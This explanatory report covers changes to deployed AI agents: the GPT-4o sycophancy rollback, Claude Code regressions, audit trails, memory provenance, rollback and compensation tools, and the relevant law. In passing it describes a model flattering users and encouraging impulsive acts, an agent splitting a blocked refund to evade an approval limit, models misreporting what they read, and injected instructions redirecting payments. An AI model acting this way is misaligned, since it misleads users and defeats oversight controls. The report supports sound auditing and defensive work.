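On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

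The update generally scored well on OpenAI's test sets. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

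By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions late that night, which it says reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI could roll back without knowing which change had caused the problem because it still had the complete earlier model.

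A DMM-Gov trigger would probably not have stopped this release. No threshold covered sycophancy, and the A/B test was already a small staged release. The test measured whether people liked the answers, and people can like an answer because it flatters them. Customer ratings of a refund procedure have the same weakness.

OpenAI said it would treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish the known limitations of smaller updates. OpenAI made these commitments in the week after the failure, so they aren't evidence of how well the new process works.

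### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Users of Claude Code began reporting worse results in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the reports to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | What earlier checks showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to reduce delays | March 4 | April 7 | Slightly worse results, but much faster |
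| Removal of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 | April 10 | No problem in code reviews, automated tests or staff use |
| An instruction to keep answers short | April 16 | April 20 | No decline in several weeks of testing |

The software was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. Claude kept working but lost track of why it had made earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repetitive. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

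The instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers unless the task needed more detail. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A limit of 1–2% on lost ability would have caught the problem before release, but only if the checks had included that test.

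Pinning the model would not have protected users, because someone who stayed on Opus 4.6 throughout could have experienced all three changes. The changes reached different groups of users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Overlapping staged releases can cause the same confusion even when each release is sensible by itself.

Anthropic could quickly reverse the effort setting and the instruction once it had decided they were mistakes. It now plans to test every change to Claude Code's instructions on each model and have more staff use the public version. It will also test changes that might make the agent less capable for longer and release them gradually. As a simple check, the shop's developer could save last month's complete agent, including its memory, and give it and the current agent the same requests each week. That could reveal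 a decline even if several small changes had combined to cause it.

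## Audit trails

Comparing an agent with last month's version can show that it has become worse at handling refunds, but not why it paid a particular one. Suppose a shop's manager cuts the return window to 14 days. A week later, a customer returns a $40 kettle 20 days after delivery, and the shop's agent refunds her. An ordinary log records the payment, and the version history contains the refund procedure and the memory summary as they stood that day. Neither links the payment to the procedure or the summary, so the developer can only guess which one led the agent to pay.

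An audit trail links an action to the records that led to it, and those records to their sources. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, also include human decisions in the trail, such as who approved a release and on what conditions. Engineers' own logs often omit these decisions. An agent's memory can't also serve as its audit trail because, as Lam and colleagues point out, newer agents rewrite their memory instead of only adding to it.

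### One refund, field by field

The table shows a completed audit record for the kettle. It combines fields that Ojewale and colleagues recommend with fields from *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026).

| Field | Entry for the refund | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time and order | June 3, 10:42, step 6 of chat 812 | Did the policy change come first? |
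| Who or what acted | The shop's agent, for which the support manager is responsible | Who has to answer for it? |
| Action | Payment tool, refund of $40, order 5517 | What exactly happened? |
| Permission | Refunds up to $200 need no approval; used once for this order | Was the agent allowed to pay? |
| Versions | Agent version 12, refund procedure version 3 | What was running? |
| Records in the context window | The manager's line (14 days), memory summary M7 (30 days), the order | What could have influenced the agent? |
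| Sources of those records | M7: the agent wrote it on February 2 from tickets 1 to 212 | Where did "30 days" come from? |
| Checks | Order less than 30 days old: passed | Which rule did the software apply? |
| Result | Payment 9031 completed | What may need repair? |

The developer can see that the agent had both figures and that the check used the old one. She can also follow the links forward from M7 to find every other refund the agent made with that summary in its context. The count beside the permission matters because an agent that retries after a crash can use one approval to pay twice.

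Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents* that a check against a rule has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or nobody can tell. For example, if refunds over $200 need approval but the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell whether the agent complied, however many refunds the log contains. Logs also need to include failed attempts. An agent whose $240 refund was blocked might pay two refunds of $120 instead, which would look normal in a log of only successful payments.

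The surrounding software should write these records, because the model may misreport what it read. The software should also label each text with its source on arrival. Otherwise, a fake message from the manager on a web page could be mistaken for a real one.

Shah and Kathrotia tested their format on 240 multi-step runs, half of which contained a planted fault, such as a false source label or a user's instruction lost when the software shortened the conversation. The full records identified the faulty step in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 48.3% for records without links to their sources, 16.7% for a log of tool calls, and 10.8% for a standard tracing format. The records averaged 524 bytes each, and writing one usually took tens of microseconds or less. The researchers planted six kinds of fault that the format's fields were designed to capture, so the test provides little evidence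 of how well the records would identify faults that nobody anticipated.

Even a complete audit trail doesn't prove what caused the refund. Ojewale and colleagues say that audit trails establish the order of events and how they connect, but not causation. M7 was in the context window, but the agent might have paid without it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a record can influence an action without justifying it, as a false memory does.

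The developer can test whether M7 influenced the result by rerunning the request without it. Chae and colleagues ran a similar comparison in their supply-chain simulation, where outdated conclusions had lowered accuracy. Accuracy recovered to 99.1% when they replaced an outdated conclusion with an unrelated statement of the same length, and was slightly higher when they removed the conclusion entirely. This shows that the conclusion's content, rather than the extra text, had lowered accuracy.

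### What each kind of record can prove

An audit trail is weak evidence if the shop can quietly edit it. One common protection is a hash chain. Software computes a short code, or hash, from each entry eᵢ together with the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone changes $40 to $400 in entry 5, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one used to compute entry 6's hash. The first three rows of the table follow a scale from Nian and colleagues.

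| Record | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only log | Nobody has deleted or reordered entries, if the storage system enforces that rule | That an administrator didn't get around the rule |
| Hash-chained log | Nobody has changed the entries up to a hash that an outsider holds | Much, if the shop can recompute the whole chain and no outsider holds a hash |
| Signed log | Someone with a particular key signed the entry | That the entry is true |
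| Derivation graph | Which sources the software recorded for each summary, note or procedure | That those sources are true or still current |

None of these proves that the log is complete, because an action the software never logged leaves no gap in the chain. Recording the start and end of each phase of a run would help, since a start without an end would stand out.

This kind of protection needn't slow an agent noticeably. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, which checks each tool call and writes a signed, hash-chained record, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

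Besides showing what to delete, a derivation graph can prevent harm. *MemLineage* (2026) uses one to control sensitive actions such as payments, and Ding and colleagues describe how it blocks an action that descends from an untrusted outside source. But an accurate graph can still contain outdated knowledge. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) points out that the link between a memory and its source remains correct after a newer record replaces that source. For example, M7 is correctly linked to tickets 1 to 212 but is still wrong about the return window.

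### Where the links break

Consolidation can permanently destroy the links between a memory and its sources. Suppose the agent's memory contains only the sentence "late refunds are allowed". It could have come from a written policy, from one exception that a manager granted, or from a customer who insisted it was true. The sentence would be the same in all three cases, so no one could tell from it which source the agent had used. The developer might find an old ticket with similar wording, but she couldn't show that the agent had used it.

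Shah and Kathrotia use the term "authority collapse" for a memory that keeps a source's claim but loses the limits the source placed on it. To prevent this, the software has to save the source links during consolidation and keep the sources for as long as the summary exists. If a summary of 200 tickets and one doubtful web page takes the lowest trust level among its sources, the web page makes the whole summary untrusted. The software can avoid this by summarizing the tickets and the web page separately or by labeling each claim with its own trust level.

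Kwon tested a check that catches some incomplete notes when the agent writes them. Software tries to recalculate the answer from the source details in the note. Later corrections succeeded for 93% of the notes that passed and for none of those that failed. The check works for totals and dates, but software can't recalculate a judgment such as "late refunds are allowed".

A developer can log every change to a model's weights and still not know which one caused a behavior. The design by Ojewale and colleagues records each fine-tuning run with its dataset version, settings, test results and a code that identifies the resulting model. These records can show what the shop trained on and who approved it, but not which support conversation taught the model to answer "30 days", because every conversation slightly changes many of the same weights.

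In the one-row example of knowledge editing, the model would give an output that neither edit was meant to produce, even if a log listed both edits correctly. The cause is easy to work out when there are only two edits, but harder to find among thousands of training conversations. Testing saved versions of the model can identify the training run that changed the answer, but to find the conversations responsible, the developer would have to retrain the model without some of them and compare the results.

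### What current systems record

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT histories that 80 regular users had obtained under European data protection law and donated. ChatGPT had stored 2,050 memories for 65 of these users. The researchers searched the message that triggered each memory for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". They found an explicit request in 84 cases, or 4%, and concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked.

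Ding and colleagues describe the 96% as memories that the system created silently and without the user's authorization. The original study shows only that the researchers detected no explicit request. OpenAI tells users in its documentation that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, and users can review and delete them. A keyword search can also miss requests that are worded differently. The paper's listed examples are in English, while more than 60% of the participants lived in Europe. Still, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar share in a larger set, where direct commands led to 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates.

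An audit depends more on whether someone can trace a memory to its source. Dash and colleagues could use identifiers in the exported data to trace each memory to the message that triggered it. But on average, only 47% of a memory's words appeared in that message, compared with 84% in the user's whole history. The link to the triggering message is therefore an incomplete record of where the memory came from. The paper's summary describes the 84% as the share of memories grounded in what users wrote, but the paper defines the measure as a share of words.

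GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated 77% of the memories as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved a memory that the user likes Nirvana. Some memories may have been rated too low because the judge couldn't see files that users had uploaded.

Public documentation for other assistants suggests a similar gap. Ding and colleagues found that users can often view, edit or delete memories but can rarely see what a derived memory came from. Google's Memory Bank goes further than most by keeping the facts its model extracted as they were before it merged them. Research prototypes are only slightly better. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found little reporting of logs that reveal tampering, and no benchmark that tests the whole chain from source to action. They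 chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed relevant work.

### AOEP-v0

Ding and colleagues designed AOEP-v0, the first version of their Always-On Evaluation Protocol, to test whether a memory system keeps the information needed to govern it. The tester feeds the system a series of events. Each event carries:

- a key that identifies a repeated write after a restart as the same operation, so that the system doesn't store it twice
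- links to the events that it follows, replaces or contradicts
- a permission number, which rises whenever someone changes what the agent may do
- its source, a trust level and, optionally, a signature
- rules on privacy and retention, such as an expiry date
- one of 11 operations, including write, delete, quarantine and roll back.

The tester hides the fields that would reveal the correct outcome, then asks neutral questions. A program reconstructs the system's state from the answers and checks that state against fixed rules, without using a language model as a judge.

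The protocol gives two scores. One counts duties met, such as recording a deletion, reporting the current permission, pointing out a conflict or logging a rollback. The other counts leaks avoided, such as not revealing a deleted address. A system that stores nothing has nothing to leak, so a combined score would reward it for doing nothing. The pilot, with seven systems and nine scenarios, shows how large that effect is.

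| System | Duties met (of 15) | Leaks avoided (of 41) | All checks (of 92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that applies the protocol's rules | 15 | 41 | 92 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 | 77 |
| Three systems that store the full text | 7 each | 40 each | 83 each |
| Imitation of Mem0 | 4 | 38 | 77 |
| Mem0, run locally | 3 | 36 | 73 |

The system with no memory scored higher than Mem0 on all checks combined, although it met none of the duties. The three full-text systems searched their records in different ways but scored the same. They could infer from the text that someone had deleted an address, but they had no field for the current permission number or for a list of rollbacks. Mem0 reduced each event to short facts and lost even more of this information. In a test modeled on customer refunds, the full-text systems also let through an attacker's instruction to redirect the payment.

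The program in the first row was built from the protocol's own rules, so its perfect score shows only that a system can meet them. The other systems used small models, with 3 to 8 billion weights in the main comparisons. Ding and colleagues did not run the most useful follow-up, which would add permission numbers, trust levels and a list of deletions to a system like Mem0. Without it, nobody knows whether such systems are unable to keep this information or their developers just left it out. The provenance check tests only whether an untrusted instruction gained authority. A system could pass it even if nobody could trace a summary to its tickets, which would leave the kettle refund unexplained.

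### A permanent log and a request to erase

A log that nobody can alter makes it hard to honor the customer's request to delete her address. If entry 4 contains the address and the developer removes it, the hash of entry 4 changes and the chain fails its check from that point on. The developer can recompute every later hash so that the chain passes again, but it will no longer match any hash that an outsider saved. Recomputing the hashes also shows that the shop can rewrite its own log.

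One option is for the log to hold a hash in place of the address, with a pointer to a separate store from which the developer can delete the address without breaking the chain. A plain hash is poor protection, though, because addresses are easy to guess. Someone with a list of 30 million addresses who can compute a million hashes a second would find the match within 30 seconds. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can test against a list without the secret key. The order number and the time of the chat may still identify the customer. Once the address is deleted, the log can prove that the agent read a record but not what was in it, so nobody can check whether the agent sent the parcel to the right place.

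Ojewale and colleagues suggest also logging redacted summaries and keeping fuller logs under stricter access, though the fuller logs still have to be erased. This approach preserves more of the explanation, but whoever writes the summary may leave in a detail that identifies the customer or remove one that an investigator needs.

Alternatively, the shop can encrypt each customer's entries with a separate key, compute the chain from the encrypted text, and destroy the key when that customer asks for deletion. The chain stays intact and copies in forgotten backups become unreadable, as in the Linera system that Ameur and colleagues built for agent memory. But the encrypted text remains, so this works only if no copy of the key survives and nobody ever breaks the encryption. Even then, the law may not treat the text as erased. If an entry covers several customers, destroying one customer's key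 must either make the entry unreadable for everyone or leave that customer's details in it.

A shop could instead delete the whole log after a fixed period. That limits how long it holds personal data, but mistakes can remain after the log is gone. If the tickets behind M7 expired after 90 days, the developer investigating the June refund could no longer check a summary from February. To avoid this, she would have to let summaries expire along with their sources.

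Recording less about sources isn't safe either, because the shop needs source links to find the notes and summaries that contain the address. For the kettle, most of the explanation is in the summary, the manager's line and the refund procedure, which the shop can keep without the customer's name. The lost parcel is harder because the explanation may depend on the address itself. The developer could record that the label didn't match the address in the chat, then erase both, but nobody could verify that finding afterward.

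## Rollback and what it cannot restore

The shop's developer can see from the audit record for the $40 kettle refund that summary M7 and the refund procedure both used the old 30-day window, and she now has to repair the damage. Ding and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rollback, which revert an agent's internal state, a partly finished task, or an effect already produced in the world.

| What needs repair | In the refund case | Possible repair | What may remain |
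|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state | M7 and the refund procedure still give 30 days | Restore or correct them | Notes the agent based on them |
| A half-finished task | The agent has added the kettle back to stock, but the software crashes before the payment | Cancel the remaining steps and reverse the finished one | Errors in the stock count, if other staff changed it in the meantime |
| An effect in the world | The customer has $40 and a confirmation email | Ask for the money back | The email, and the loss if she refuses |

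Each repair fixes only one problem. Loading last month's memory doesn't recover the $40, and recovering the $40 leaves M7 in place to cause another wrong refund.

Rollback appears in only 27 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, the fewest for any of the ten stages they tracked. That count combines all three kinds of rollback, and they think it almost certainly overstates the work on reversing outside effects, the hardest kind. They also say their collection covers a chosen area and is not a census, so the count doesn't measure what share of deployed agents can roll back, or how well they do it.

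### Undoing changes to memory

ChronoMem lets a user roll back an agent's memory with a request in plain language. It works as follows:

1. When the agent writes to memory, ChronoMem adds the change to a log, saves a snapshot of the whole memory, and stores a short description of what changed.
2. When someone asks to undo something, the software searches these descriptions twice, once for matching words and once for similar meaning.
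3. It merges the two lists by giving each version a score of 1/(k + r₁) + 1/(k + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the version's ranks in the lists and k is a constant, usually 60.
4. A separate model compares the best candidates with the request and picks one.
5. The software loads that snapshot, makes it the current memory and deletes every later version. If the agent uses a separate search index, the software then tries to update it to match.

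The scoring in step 3 favors versions that do fairly well in both searches. With k at 60, a version that ranks third in both lists scores 0.0317, while one that ranks first in one list and tenth in the other scores 0.0307.

Su and colleagues tested ChronoMem on two sets of long conversations, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench. The agent took in a whole conversation, received a request to go back to an earlier point, and answered questions as if nothing later had happened. The requests contained no dates or version numbers. The table compares ChronoMem with the best alternative in each test, which was the combined search without step 4 for choosing a version and ordinary retrieval from the unrestored memory for answering questions. All figures are percentages, and Llama 3.1 8B generated the answers.

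| Measure | LoCoMo: alternative | LoCoMo: ChronoMem | MemoryAgentBench: alternative | MemoryAgentBench: ChronoMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right version ranked first | 12.0 | 20.5 | 24.3 | 33.4 |
| Right version in the top five | 28.1 | 38.9 | 53.8 | 60.2 |
| Chosen version within two of the right one | 17.9 | 31.2 | 40.5 | 58.0 |
| Score on questions after rollback | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.5 | 53.8 |

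The question score is F1 (word overlap with the correct answer) on LoCoMo and accuracy on MemoryAgentBench. For ChronoMem's choice of version on MemoryAgentBench, this report uses the 33.4% and 60.2% in the paper's table, but the paper's text gives 39.4% and 65.2%.

Restoring the memory worked much better than telling the model to ignore later events. With that instruction and its memory unchanged, the model scored 2.3% on LoCoMo and 0.8% on MemoryAgentBench. With the same instruction and the full conversation, it scored 19.3% and 21.3%, which was still worse than with ordinary retrieval. Telling an agent to "forget what you learned last week" is therefore unlikely to do much by itself.

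ChronoMem's weak point is choosing which version to restore. On LoCoMo, its first choice was wrong about four times in five. Restoring a neighboring version may do no harm if it holds the same facts, but restoration deletes all later versions, so going back too far also destroys the version the user wanted. The shop's developer could use the plain-language search to get a short list of versions, check it herself, and copy the whole history before restoring anything. She could also skip the search by giving ChronoMem an exact version number.

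Even restoring the right version doesn't reverse everything. If the update to the search index fails, a search could return records that the restored memory no longer contains. ChronoMem also doesn't change outside systems, so the customer keeps the $40.

Restoring a snapshot can also bring back things that the shop removed on purpose. Suppose the shop erased a customer's address on June 5 and the manager withdrew the agent's permission to pay refunds over $100 on June 6. Restoring a snapshot from June 1 returns the address to memory, and the permission too if the snapshot includes it. Ding and colleagues warn that reversing an action must not revive authority that the agent has already used up. The developer therefore needs to keep a list of deletions and permission changes outside the snapshots and reapply it after every restoration.

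### Restoring the computer the agent works on

Many agents, especially those that write software, work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with its own files and running programs. Restoring such an agent's notes does not undo its other changes, such as installing packages, editing files or starting a database. Restoring only the files can also fail, because a program that is still running may hold in memory the contents of a file that no longer exists.

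*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves files and the memory of running programs together. It takes advantage of how little changes between steps. In the coding tasks studied, a step changed about 12% of program memory and 0.005% of the files on average. DeltaBox freezes the existing files, puts later changes in a new layer on top, and keeps a frozen copy of the running program. To roll back, it switches to the older layers and starts a new program from the frozen copy.

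Saving took DeltaBox 10.83 milliseconds, which overlapped with the agent's wait for the language model, and restoring took 1.86 milliseconds on average. E2B, a widely used sandbox service that the researchers ran on their own machines, took 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to restore. Speed matters because these agents abandon an approach and return to an earlier point many times in one task. Saving and restoring took 39% to 51% of the total time with the older systems and 1% to 2% with DeltaBox.

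Checkpoints can also be used to recover from a crash. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents could complete without interruption, crashed each run once at a random point, and replayed the recorded steps after recovery. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 8% to 13% of runs ended correctly when the software restored only the conversation, and 28% to 42% when it restored the files too. With Crab, which also restores running programs, all runs ended correctly. Crab saves a checkpoint only when a step has changed something that later steps may need, so more than three-quarters of steps need no checkpoint. Even with the crash, runs took at most 1.9% longer than uninterrupted ones.

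An agent can repair a broken environment by itself, but not reliably. In a smaller test where a live model continued the work after a crash, agents finished 28% of tasks when only the conversation was restored and 34% when the files were restored too.

All these results apply only inside the sandbox. Dong and colleagues state that DeltaBox undoes nothing on remote systems. After a restoration, software can safely repeat a request that changes nothing, such as downloading a package. A write to a remote database requires a transaction run by the database itself, a delay before the write is sent, or a compensating action.

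### How a restored agent can pay twice

Restoration can cause new harm when the restored work includes steps missing from the agent's record. In an example from Wu and colleagues, one step writes "a" to a file and the next adds "b". If the software restores the finished file but the agent's record includes only the first step, the agent adds "b" again and the file reads "abb". Crab prevents this by giving the agent saved responses from the earlier run until it has caught up, instead of running the commands again.

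The same mismatch can occur with money. Suppose the software saves a checkpoint at 10:41, the agent pays a valid $40 refund at 10:42, and the sandbox crashes at 10:43. The restored agent sees that a refund is due and has no record of paying it, so it pays again, and the customer receives $80. A more complete checkpoint would not help, because the payment is recorded at the bank, outside the sandbox. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) compares checkpoint systems and also finds that broader coverage doesn't guarantee safe recovery.

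The remedy is to record each completed external action in a log that restoring the agent doesn't change. Before the restored agent pays the refund, the software checks the log, finds the receipt from 10:42 and returns it to the agent instead of calling the bank. *ACRFence* (2026) proposes a tool of this kind for irreversible actions. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), which sets out rules for software that pauses and resumes agents, says Crab's saved responses serve the same purpose.

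For this to work, the log has to identify a refund by details such as the order and the amount, because a language model may word its second request differently or attach a new request number. The software also has to write an entry both before and after it contacts the bank, so that a crash in between shows up as a payment that may or may not have gone through. Some payment services accept a unique key with each request and ignore a repeat with the same key, so the software can safely try again. Otherwise it has to ask the bank or a person. The system in *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) similarly doesn't resend an action that has already gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed, and it refers a task to a person if the task stopped partway through a command.

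### Delaying actions that nobody can take back

A transaction groups several steps so that they take effect together or not at all. Databases have long worked this way, and two systems from 2026 extend the idea to agents' tools. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, sort actions by how easily software can reverse them. In the shop, an agent handling a return might take three kinds of action:

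- It reserves a replacement kettle. Atomix lets this happen at once and cancels the reservation if the task fails.
- It writes a note to a local file. Atomix holds the note back and saves it when the task is complete.
- It pays the refund and sends an email. Atomix holds both until every earlier step has succeeded and no conflicting work on the same order is still under way.

The agent meanwhile receives a message that the email is in the queue, so it can carry on with its work.

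The test used 500 tasks in which the agent prepared a message that should never go out, because a tool had failed, the information was out of date, or the agent had dropped the plan.

| Method | Messages wrongly sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after the failure | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the message wrongly classified | 300 |

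Compensation and checkpoints both did badly. Compensation cannot unsend an email, and agents restored from checkpoints repeated calls that had already taken effect. Two older transaction methods also blocked every message that should not have gone out, but they needed about two to three times as much code for each tool. Every method delivered all 500 messages in a matching set that should have gone out.

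Atomix's advantage was less clear on whole tasks. In simulated retail service with a 30% chance of a fault at each tool call, agents using Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, and agents using checkpoints completed 16. Agents using the other methods completed at most 7%. A retailer that mainly wants to recover from crashes might do as well with checkpoints, but one whose agent sends payments and emails would have good reason to delay sending them.

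The last row of the table shows how much Atomix depends on the developer's labels. If a developer marks refunds as reversible because the shop can in theory ask for the money back, Atomix pays them immediately. Delaying two outside actions also can't guarantee that both will succeed or neither will. The bank may accept the refund, and the email server may then fail. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software above the level of the tools can prevent this, so Atomix retries, stops, and records which action went out. It makes sense to pay before sending the email, so that no customer is told about a refund that never arrived.

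None of this would have stopped the kettle refund, because every step succeeded and the payment was the action the agent had chosen. A transaction would have helped only if the software had checked the order against the current policy before releasing the payment. Atomix supports such a check, but the developer has to write it.

Cordon applies an agent's file changes to a separate copy, holds outside actions in an outbox, and tracks which results led to which actions. It examines the task as a whole before releasing anything. In one example, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarizes it and prepares a chat message. Each step looks normal, but together they could leak the key. In its main test, Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows before any damage, while controls modeled on existing defenses stopped 14. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon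 tracks, so the result is little evidence of how well it would catch other mistakes, such as an outdated refund window.

Cordon also undoes local changes more completely than the usual tools. In 15 trials of scripted failures, it rolled back in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and work could resume every time. When files were restored with Git, the standard version control tool, work could not resume in any trial and 73 differences typically remained, because Git doesn't restore files it isn't tracking. A more thorough Git cleanup succeeded in 12 of the 15 trials but didn't restore changed file permissions.

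### Compensating for what has already happened

Once an action has taken effect, the remaining option is compensation. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) combines compensation with checkpoints so that local files and remote records are rolled back together. It sits between the agent and a remote database. Before each change, it copies the rows that the change will affect, and afterward it records which rows are new. To roll back, it goes through the changes from last to first, restores the old values and deletes the new rows, then restores the sandbox. This added 1% to 3% to the time taken by system and database administration tasks.

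Planarian refuses any request it can't reverse, and the prototype handles only SQL databases. The shop's agent could therefore use it to update an order but not to pay a refund. This rule is safe for an agent that experiments with data, but an agent that answers customers has to do some things that nobody can reverse.

Putting old values back also assumes that nobody else has changed them, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the shop has eight kettles in stock:

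| Event | Stock after it |
|---|---|
| Start | 8 |
| The agent wrongly records a returned kettle | 9 |
| A customer in the store buys one | 8 |
| The software restores the value from before the agent's change | 8 |
| Correct stock | 7 |

Restoring the old value erases the sale, but subtracting the kettle that the agent added would give the correct count of seven. A compensating action should therefore reverse only the agent's own change, so someone has to design one for each type of action.

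Payments are even harder to reverse. The shop can ask the customer to return the $40 refund, but she may have spent it, and she did nothing wrong. If she agrees, her bank statement still shows a refund and a charge, and she has had the trouble of dealing with both. Reversals can also fail, and Atomix keeps a separate record of tasks in which one failed or an irreversible action had already happened, so that a person can deal with them.

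### Going back or correcting forward

Correcting forward means fixing the fault in the present state instead of returning to an earlier one. To choose between this and a rollback, the developer has to compare what she would lose by rolling back with what she might fail to fix in the present state.

Rollback works best in a sandbox where nobody else depends on the agent's latest changes. When Wu and colleagues gave agents a rollback tool, the agents stopped using a series of commands to clean up mistakes, which saved up to 29% of the time in case studies. In a Mario game, an agent that could return to earlier states with Planarian scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't. Rollback also makes sense when a fault is serious, recent and hard to locate, as with the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

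M7 is a different case because the agent wrote it on February 2. Restoring the memory from February 1 would erase four months of useful notes to correct one number, and the developer already knows the right number. She should suspend automatic refunds, change M7 and the refund procedure to 14 days, and use the links in the audit trail to find notes based on the old figure. If those links were missing and the error had spread through hundreds of notes, restoring an old memory and adding back the good notes might be less work than finding the bad ones.

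Rolling back without removing the cause of a fault can also let it recur. The tickets behind M7 all describe the old window. If the developer restores the memory from February 1 without correcting the tickets, the agent may summarize them again and reach the same conclusion. ChronoMem (Su et al.) is designed to make the restored agent behave as if the later events had never happened, which suits a user who regrets telling it something. Planarian (Guo et al.) instead restores the environment but keeps the agent's knowledge of its failed attempts, so that it can try something else. The shop needs Planarian's approach, with a note recording when the 30-day rule ended.

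The choice between undoing and finishing a half-finished task often depends on whether the agent has made the payment. If a valid refund fails before the payment, the software can cancel the return and start again. If the payment has been made and only the email is missing, sending the email is much better than reclaiming a refund the customer is entitled to.

The shop must decide whether reclaiming wrong refunds that customers have already received is fair and worth the money. Suppose the audit trail lists 25 refunds of $40 that the agent paid after day 14. If trying to reclaim each one takes $15 of staff time and two in five customers pay, the shop recovers an average of $16 per refund. It would do better to let customers keep the money than to annoy 25 people who relied on its word for a net gain of $1 each. But a mismatch between the agent's settings and its payment tool could give a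 customer $4,000 for a $40 kettle, and that would be worth a phone call to reclaim.

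## What laws and standards require when a deployed agent changes

So far the shop has decided for itself which changes to its agent to test, record and reverse. For some agents, the law determines part of that decision. As of December 2026, few binding rules deal with agents that change while in use, and the EU's most detailed ones don't apply yet.

The table compares six instruments. The FDA regulates medical devices in the United States, NIST is the US standards agency, and OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes security advice.

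| Instrument | Status | Changes it covers | Who is responsible | What to record | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Binding, but postponed | Changes that affect compliance or purpose | The provider, and partly the deployer | Automatic logs, technical documentation | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a faulty system |
| GDPR | Binding now | Any storage or use of personal data | The company that decides how to use the data | Evidence of compliance | Erase personal data on a valid request |
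| FDA change control plans | Voluntary to propose, binding once authorized | Planned changes to AI in medical devices | The manufacturer | The plan and the test results | Don't release a change that fails its tests |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Any change after deployment | The organization using it | Monitoring and change plans | Be able to deactivate the system |
| OWASP guidance | Voluntary | Malicious writes to memory | Developers and operators | Integrity checks, snapshots | Roll back to a snapshot |
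| Singapore framework | Voluntary | Changes and actions that create risk | The organization deploying the agent | An identity for each agent, and who answers for it | Weigh how reversible each action is |

### Which changes the AI Act treats as substantial

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists sorting job applications, scoring exams and judging credit among them. Paying refunds is not on the list. If the shop bought a second agent to rank job applicants, most of the duties would fall on the provider, the company that put the agent on the market, and some would fall on the shop, as the deployer.

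A company can also become a provider without building an AI system from scratch. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that licenses a general-purpose system and builds a tool on it to filter CVs. The company takes on the provider's duties because it has given the system a high-risk purpose. The law is less clear when staff only use a general assistant to summarize CVs.

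Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in this assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment. Under EU guidance on product rules, the provider needn't repeat tests on aspects that the change didn't affect.

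The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes that result from this learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them at the start and documented them. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which could cover an agent that rewrites its stored procedures as well as one that retrains its weights. The provider of the hiring agent might plan for it to save applicants' working hours and interview notes, but not general lessons about whom managers prefer. If the agent began to save such lessons, the exception would no longer protect the provider.

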